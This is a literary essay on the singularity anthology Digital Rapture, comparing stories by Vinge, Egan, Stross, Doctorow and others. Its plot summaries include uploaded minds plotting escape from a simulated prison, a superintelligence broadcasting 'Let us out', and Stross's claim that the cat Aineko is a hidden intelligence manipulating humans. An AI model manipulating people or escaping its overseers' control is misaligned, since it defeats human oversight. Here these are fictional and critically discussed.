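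Drugs can't explain why there are two Ellens. The two women share every memory up to the day they took a recruitment test for a professor, Gerry Reich, and everyone else they ask took the same test. The characters work out that they are uploads, copies of people's minds that run as software, and that the campus is a simulation. One of the analysts reads a number in the email's header as Mandarin for 917. That leads them to a steel door in a pit near the top of the hill, and Dixie Mae opens it with a tapping code she invented as a child.

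They also work out Reich's business by comparing the buildings. He restarts each team from the beginning when its shift ends. The support staff get six days of classes and one day of answering customers, and then they arrive again, as keen as ever. The markers get a single day. The analysts spend three months on one hour of internet traffic, then start again on a different hour. Reich isolates teams with longer shifts more strictly, because they have more time to notice something. Rob Lusk, who is Reich's best graduate student, and Dan Eastland, a chemist, are behind the steel door. They think they are starting a year's work on quantum computers. Lusk credits some brilliant recent results to a team at another university, but they are his own from the previous run. He is now on his 1,237th run. At the thousandfold speed that Dixie Mae mentions, each of his years takes less than nine hours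 outside.

Nobody on the campus is harsh to anyone. The staff have tennis courts, a pool and enough time to do the work properly. Reich doesn't need to overwork people because he can rerun their first day over and over. He takes away everything that would have come after it, such as getting better at the job, getting bored and getting promoted. Dixie Mae is worth copying because she hopes to work her way up from customer support. Reich also dupes his informer, Victor, who spies on the others because Reich has promised to merge him back into his body afterwards. The Ellens explain that this is impossible, but Victor triggers his escape device anyway, and it probably just deletes him.

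The title is a pun on web cookies, the small pieces of data that let a website recognise a returning visitor when its server keeps no record of earlier visits. Reich has to carry Lusk's research over from one run to the next, so Lusk and Eastland hide a file in it. But a freshly restarted Lusk doesn't know the file is there, and Reich could find any hint they left in Lusk's own data, so they hide the key in an email to a stranger in another building. The first success was luck. At the end of another failed year, probably drunk, they sent an obscenity to the customer support address, and on the next run it reached Dixie Mae, who came up the hill in a fury. Since then each set of prisoners has improved the message, and the file has grown to about a terabyte of history, tactics and security holes. Before she goes back to lose her memory, Dixie Mae helps write the next email because she knows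 best what will make her angry.

The prisoners in Vinge's essay have years of uninterrupted time in which to plan. Reich's resets deny uploads that time, which makes them a better defence than any Vinge discusses there, but the hidden file lets the uploads recover it a little at a time. The plot depends on the convenient premise that Reich can read what uploads type but not what they think. In "Crystal Nights", by contrast, the Thought Police can follow the Phites' thoughts until the Phites alter their brains. Reich's prisoners may still lose, because he has asked Lusk for an advance that would let him edit uploads' memories, and the Ellens fear that they would then no longer recognise the clues. The story ends as the women walk back to be reset, with the revolt still only a plan.

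The Ellens know their science fiction and list precedents for their situation. One is Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), about a scientist who breeds a fast-living species to do his inventing. It is probably a model for "Crystal Nights" too. Another is "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955) by Frederik Pohl, whose "Day Million" is in the first part of the anthology. In the 1955 story, advertisers test their campaigns on people who live through the same day again and again. That day is 15 June, which is also the date in Building 0999, surely on purpose.

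### Altered people and who pays for them

The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* is a freak of biology rather than a built or copied mind, born after eleven months in the womb with an intellect beyond anyone else's. Tachyon Publications calls the excerpt, "Thought and Action", Chapter Six, but it is the fifth of twenty-two chapters in the American edition, *Odd John* (Stapledon, 1936). John, nearly nine, spends his days reading Plato, Spinoza and Kant, whom he finds brilliant but full of glaring mistakes, and his nights burgling the neighbours to get money and experience. One night Smithson, a friendly policeman who has unknowingly taught him much of his technique, catches him hanging by his fingertips from a house. In about three seconds John realizes that he is a different species with a task of his own, to "advance the spirit" on this planet, and that arrest would ruin it. He drops on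 Smithson and stabs him through the heart. Then he goes to Smithson's house to kill the man's wife, who has cancer, as a kindness, but finds the household awake.

John says that the killing "just had to be", and Cliff similarly keeps asking himself what choice he had. Stapledon is harder to argue with than Egan, because John doesn't pretend that Smithson is less than a person. John hates killing him, but feels better as soon as he has decided to do it and has no remorse afterwards. His biographer, an ordinary man who calls himself John's trusty hound, describes this with more wonder than horror, so readers have to raise the objection themselves. The excerpt needs more context than the stories around it, but it is the only selection in these two parts that shows up close a superior mind deciding that an ordinary life is worth less than its plans.

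Rudy Rucker and Eileen Gunn's "Hive Mind Man" treats Vinge's third route, people joined to computers, as comedy. According to Willmetts, a wastrel links his brain to the internet and becomes popular around the world. He is far from the sinister elite that Vinge worried would result from amplifying a few individuals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later reprinted the story in *Pwning Tomorrow* (EFF, 2015), whose introduction places it among stories in which corporate marketing has become more pervasive and controlling. On that reading, the man gives up privacy and independence for fame, much as people already do online.

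"Sunken Gardens" belongs to Bruce Sterling's Shaper/Mechanist series, in which the Shapers remake themselves through genetics and the Mechanists through machinery. On a Mars slowly becoming habitable, members of defeated factions compete to seed a crater with rival ecosystems. Only the winner can leave the surface and join the rulers in orbit. These people are still subject to politics after altering themselves, and the technology that could make a world liveable has become a way to decide who gets promoted.

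The narrator of Levine's "Firewall" looks after a computer network. At the start he is in a dark office, chewing gum and watching the news from China, where something he has long feared has begun, while he checks his own systems for signs of it. The story first appeared in *Transhuman* (2008), whose editors introduce it as being about the moment when humanity realizes that everything is changing and each person has to decide what to do. Even people who would have preferred no change must therefore make a choice. *Transhuman* covers much the same subjects as *Digital Rapture*. In her acknowledgements, co-editor Toni Weisskopf thanks the publisher Jim Baen for passing on his fascination with nanotechnology and the singularity, according to Baen Books.

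Justina Robson sets "Cracklegrackle" in the same universe as her novel *Natural History*, where engineers have created the Forged, people of human descent whose bodies are designed for particular kinds of work. Some of them are spaceships. In the story, a father looks for his missing daughter with help from one of the Forged. The Forged have abilities that no ordinary human has, but they are born into a job. This raises the same worry as Cliff's plan to breed gratitude into the Phites, which is whether a maker may choose somebody's purpose in advance. "Cracklegrackle" was the only story in these two parts that Frelik thought would "maybe" convey the real strangeness of a singularity.

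### Which stories belong

Frelik liked "The Cookie Monster" but doubted that it was a singularity story, since it "hardly assumes machinic super-intelligence". He granted that the Shapers and Mechanists in "Sunken Gardens" remake themselves with singularity technologies, but said that they don't live in a post-singularity universe.

If the singularity has to involve a superintelligent machine, he is right about both. Nothing on Reich's campus is smarter than a good graduate student, and the Ellens say outright that his theories couldn't produce a true AI. But that test would also exclude *Odd John*, which has no thinking machines, and probably "Hive Mind Man". It doesn't fit Vinge's essay either, where two of the four routes to superhuman intelligence enhance people, by joining them to computers or by improving their brains biologically.

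"The Cookie Monster" has a stronger claim than Frelik allows. Lusk began as a single upload on the best hardware of 2011, in the equivalent of a one-room flat. His discoveries gave Reich a bigger computer, which had room for Eastland and then for whole teams, and Reich now wants a machine a million times larger. This is close to I. J. Good's loop, except that the designer never gets cleverer. Reich gets more minds and faster ones, which Vinge counted as superhumanity, though only the weak kind.

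Frelik's doubts about "Sunken Gardens" are harder to answer. Vinge's routes to the singularity all require greater intelligence, so new bodies alone don't qualify. Some of Sterling's Shapers are far more intelligent than we are, but even they don't set off runaway growth in intelligence. The factions scheme, trade and fight for status on Mars, and a reader from 1984 could understand everything they do.

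## Stories set after the change, and the problem of writing them

Vinge's "opaque wall" is a problem for forecasters and a worse one for storytellers. If the minds that come after us are beyond our understanding, no writer can portray them accurately in a story that readers can follow. Frelik thinks every author who writes past the singularity has this problem, and he suspects it is why so few stories in *Digital Rapture* really stretch the reader's mind.

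The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists several ways around the problem. A writer can stop before the event and describe the strain as it approaches, as David Marusek does in the series that begins with *Counting Heads* (2005). A writer can skip over it, as Vinge does in *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters spend the crucial years in suspended animation and wake to find everybody else gone. A writer can also show events from outside, through people who stay more or less human. Or the story can be set among posthumans but centre on an untypical one whom today's readers can like.

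Vinge later found another way around the problem in his Zones of Thought novels, which began with *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). He turned the barrier in time into a barrier in space. The physics of the galaxy limits how intelligent anything can become near the centre, and superintelligences live only in the outermost region, so ordinary characters can have adventures in the regions nearby. Stephens admires the trick but calls it "an admission of defeat" for a writer of hard science fiction, because Vinge can't explain how physics works in the higher zones.

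### Asimov and Pohl

The two stories in the anthology's first part were written before Vinge stated the problem, and both get around it neatly.

In "The Last Question", Asimov repeatedly skips ahead in time. In 2061, two drunk technicians ask the giant computer Multivac whether anyone will ever be able to reverse entropy, the slow running-down of the universe. It replies that it has insufficient data. In later scenes the people who ask are settlers on a starship, then immortals, then minds without bodies, and finally a single merged Man. The computer also gets harder to picture, until it no longer exists in ordinary space. But somebody always asks the same question and gets the same reply. Long after the stars have gone out and the last human mind has joined the machine, it works out the answer and says, "Let there be light!" We can follow these beings because we know exactly what they want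 to know, and the machine is even easier to follow because it wants only to answer.

The narrator of Pohl's "Day Million" promises a love story about a boy and a girl, then admits this is hardly true. Don is a spaceman whose body is largely metal. Dora has gills, a tail and a silky pelt, and is genetically male. They meet, marry, exchange recordings of themselves and never see each other again. This suits them both, because each can plug in the other's recording at any time. The narrator expects the reader to be disgusted, and asks how the reader's own life would look to Attila the Hun.

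It's a good retort, but it assumes that we are to Dora as Attila is to us. That makes us like Vinge's Mark Twain, who could catch up in a day or two, rather than his goldfish, and Pohl does catch his readers up in a few pages.

### "Nightfall"

"Nightfall" is the sixth of nine chapters in Stross's *Accelerando* (2005). Its characters are uploads who crew a starship the size of a drinks can. They have sent copies of themselves through an alien communications router three light-years from home. Their leader, Amber Macx, wakes in a bedroom that reminds her of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A ghost tells her that she has been dead for a third of a million years, that Earth is about eighty thousand light-years away and that humanity has died out at least twice. The ghost wants her to get rid of a monster, and offers her a line of credit and a reality of her own.

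Almost all of this is a lie. The monster is Amber's own robot cat, Aineko, and the ghost has edited her memory so that she can't see it. By the cat's reckoning, they are about sixteen light-years from Earth, and about eighteen minutes have passed outside. The ghosts are corporations, legal instruments that breed and compete without human owners. "We came in through the coin slot," explains Pierre, Amber's lover, because the ghosts use conscious visitors as money.

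The place is a Matrioshka brain, a swarm of computronium made by taking planets apart, half a light-hour across and four hundred times the mass of Earth. Its builders have vanished. Su Ang, another of the crew, guesses that they grew too big and complex to travel, since anyone who left would have fallen too far behind on the news. If most civilisations end up like this, that would also explain why no aliens have visited us. Amber and Pierre have a nastier theory, that the builders' own companies spent them.

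Amber is disappointed because she expected exotic superscience. Although the numbers are too big for a human to count, she finds "nothing fundamentally incomprehensible" here. Stross uses her disappointment as a clue that the ghosts are not what they seem, but it is also a fair criticism of the story. The brain does contain stranger places, universes whose physics can't support a human mind. Ang says that to go there, you would have to be rewritten in a new kind of logic, and might no longer be yourself. Nobody goes, so the story never shows these places.

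Instead we get a very enjoyable swindle. Sadeq, the crew's Muslim cleric, has been shut in a false paradise full of mindless beauties. He rebuilds it as the Iranian city of his youth, with mindless citizens, and alien parasites move into their bodies. Amber trades the city to the ghost for a way out, passing it off as a human civilisation. A fugitive corporation disguised as a two-metre slug then supplies the laser power for the voyage home.

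Religious scruples, embarrassment, love and a talent for fraud are among the human traits that survive uploading. The successors want to trade, and Amber can cheat them because she knows how greedy companies behave. The successors are convincing as corporations but much less convincing as minds beyond ours.

In a 2013 blog post, Stross insisted that *Accelerando* only looks optimistic. Most of humanity dies in the background, and people who can't compete become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo". He also said that Aineko is really a vast, calculating intelligence that appears as a cat because it has learned that humans are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy. If so, "Nightfall" does contain a greater mind after all, and Amber strokes it without suspecting what it is.

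### "Coelacanths"

Robert Reed's "Coelacanths" is named after a fish that scientists knew only from fossils and thought had died out with the dinosaurs, until a trawler caught one off South Africa in 1938. In the story, the living fossils are human beings, small survivors in a world that others run.

Frelik describes it as a story of our world "with a marginal human presence", and finds it almost ironic that the story is one of the easiest in the book to follow. I'd expect that of a story seen from outside, through witnesses who are underfoot.

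People at the edge of somebody else's world can get by without understanding its owners, just as a sparrow in a railway station can find crumbs and get out of the way without knowing what a timetable is. The reader can follow these people's stories without understanding the owners either.

The two animals also imply different fates. Dodos died out after sailors found them, while coelacanths survived in deep water where hardly anyone looked. Stross's humans are in danger because their successors can use them. Reed's title suggests that being unimportant is the safest position after a singularity.

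### "True Names"

*True Names* (Doctorow and Rosenbaum, 2008) is told from the successors' point of view, and no humans appear in it. Doctorow, introducing a podcast of the novella in *True Names Part 01* (2008), described it as a war between "vast, post-Singularity intelligences" that are trying to corner the universe's supply of computation before its heat death. At one point, the organisers of a wedding delete the records of how biological life gave rise to software because they need the space for the party.

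The war has three sides. Beebe is a quarrelsome society of programs that regards every star that isn't computing as a waste and wants to turn all matter into more Beebe. Demiurge is a single self spread over light-years and held together by strict policy. She converts only one per cent of the matter she reaches and guards the rest, because she loves the strange things matter does when left alone. Brobdignag is a mindless replicator that copies itself perfectly and eats everything. Long ago, when none of her plans could stop Brobdignag, Demiurge released part of herself from policy and told it to try anything, and that part became Beebe.

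A story told by Beebe as a whole would probably be unreadable, so Doctorow and Rosenbaum follow the programs inside it, which live below its conscious thought and are roughly human in scale. The most powerful is Nadia, a "strategy", who can reproduce only with a "filter", a program that rewrites her and dies in the process. A parody of the first line of *Pride and Prejudice* introduces her, and what follows is largely a comedy of courtship. Nadia wants Alonzo, a modest filter, partly because the philosopher Paquette loves him and has information that Nadia needs. He accepts her, then outwits her by making their child an enormous filter, which she can't absorb as she could another strategy.

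The story takes its title from *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), a novella about computer hackers. The novella begins with the sorcerers of legend, who hid their true names because even a weak enemy who learned one could enslave them. In the later story, the equivalent of a true name is a complete model of a person. Nadia buys recordings of Alonzo's whole life, along with his private journals, until she can run a copy of him. Then she tries to "solve" him, which would let her produce any Alonzo she liked, including one who adored her. He finds the idea of being known so completely both horrific and erotic.

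Copies cause a better twist later. Demiurge runs simulations of Beebe to study her enemy, and takes a Paquette out of one of them to talk. This Paquette discovers a test that tells a mind whether its world is simulated, and by whom. She applies it and finds that Demiurge's own universe is a simulation run by Beebe. Demiurge then abandons her lifelong policy and turns ninety-nine per cent of the matter around her into a machine for escaping and a message that reads "Let us out". This is consistent with her purpose of protecting real, physical variety, because a simulated universe has none.

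Demiurge is the most successful alien in these stories because her purpose is unlike ours but clear enough to explain what she does, even though we can't imagine being her. Beebe's programs are much more like us. The narrator remarks that those who suddenly acquire huge resources "aren't smarter in any qualitative sense", which fits Vinge's idea of weak superhumanity.

Vector's *Digital Humanity* praises the two authors for keeping the many copies of each character distinct while giving them a coherent core. This is an achievement, and it is why the story is readable. Paquette stays kind, curious and a little vain about her mathematics however often she forks and merges.

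### Rajaniemi and Bear

The book's last two stories are short and closer to fable. In Rajaniemi's "The Server and the Dragon", a machine at the edge of the galaxy waits for network traffic that never comes, and makes a small universe inside itself before a dragon arrives. All the characters are machines or something like them, but readers can still understand a lonely creator who is pleased to have a visitor.

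Elizabeth Bear's "The Inevitable Heat Death of the Universe" opens with a woman cutting a man out of the belly of a shark. The narrator then mocks the usual excuse for such scenes, that the shark isn't really a shark and human language can't describe what is really happening. The narrator insists that the shark is a shark and tells the reader, "You are a God." Willmetts complains that this line points to the problem without solving it. That seems right, but Bear, like Pohl forty years earlier, at least talks to the reader about the problem instead of hiding it. The Encyclopedia's list doesn't include this method.

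### Too strange, or not strange enough

The critics disagree about whether these stories are too strange. Willmetts observes that people once made gods in their own image because such gods were relevant to their problems, and asks how we can relate to beings with no connection to what we are today. Klimchynskaya struggled to follow the last few stories and joked that they required a physics degree or a copy of Wikipedia downloaded to the brain. Frelik wanted more strangeness. He thought "Nightfall" definitely conveyed some of the singularity's "ultimate estrangement" and "True Names" probably did, but he found even Egan's "Crystal Nights" relatively easy.

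Klimchynskaya and Frelik may be describing different things. A page of "True Names" can be very hard to read, with its qubits, checksums and rootkits, and "Nightfall" never explains that "ackles" are access controls. But these two stories are often denser than they are strange, because the difficulty is mostly vocabulary. Once readers have learned the words, they find a forced marriage, a custody dispute, a kidnapping or a con.

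That is also a reply to Willmetts. Beings with no relation to us hardly appear in the book, and those that do, such as Brobdignag or the universes that can't run a human mind, stay in the background. Frelik's complaint is stronger. Including Greg Bear's "The Judgment Engine", which Frelik calls a "mind-burner", might have met it, but would presumably have lost Klimchynskaya altogether.

### Stross's complaint and Stephens's reply

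With his remark about the punchbowl, Stross was complaining about other writers' options as much as about Vinge. In the version Stephens quotes, he says near-future science fiction writers may politely pretend the singularity isn't there, "but everyone has to deal with it". Frelik sees a further difficulty for hard science fiction, because if nobody can reason past Vinge's wall, each vision of the other side is as good as any other.

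Stephens replies that the singularity need not be a "genre-killer". He argues that Stross, Doctorow, MacLeod, Rucker and others treat it as an "elastic metaphor" for the hopes and fears of the early twenty-first century, not as a prophecy they have to get right. His main example is *Accelerando*. He compares its posthuman economy to financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. Derivatives seem to operate independently of people, although people made them and bear the losses. The ghosts in "Nightfall" fit this comparison well because they trade in conscious beings without caring what those beings are.

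Stephens also says that Stross directly depicts the unimaginable event that Vinge avoided. The Encyclopedia says that the characters of *Accelerando* witness the singularity from outside, which seems more accurate judging by "Nightfall". Humanity makes itself obsolete during this chapter. Companies break up Mercury, Venus becomes a cloud of debris, and hundreds of millions of people give up their bodies. Stross summarizes all of this in a few paragraphs, while Amber and her crew are light-years away trying to get home.
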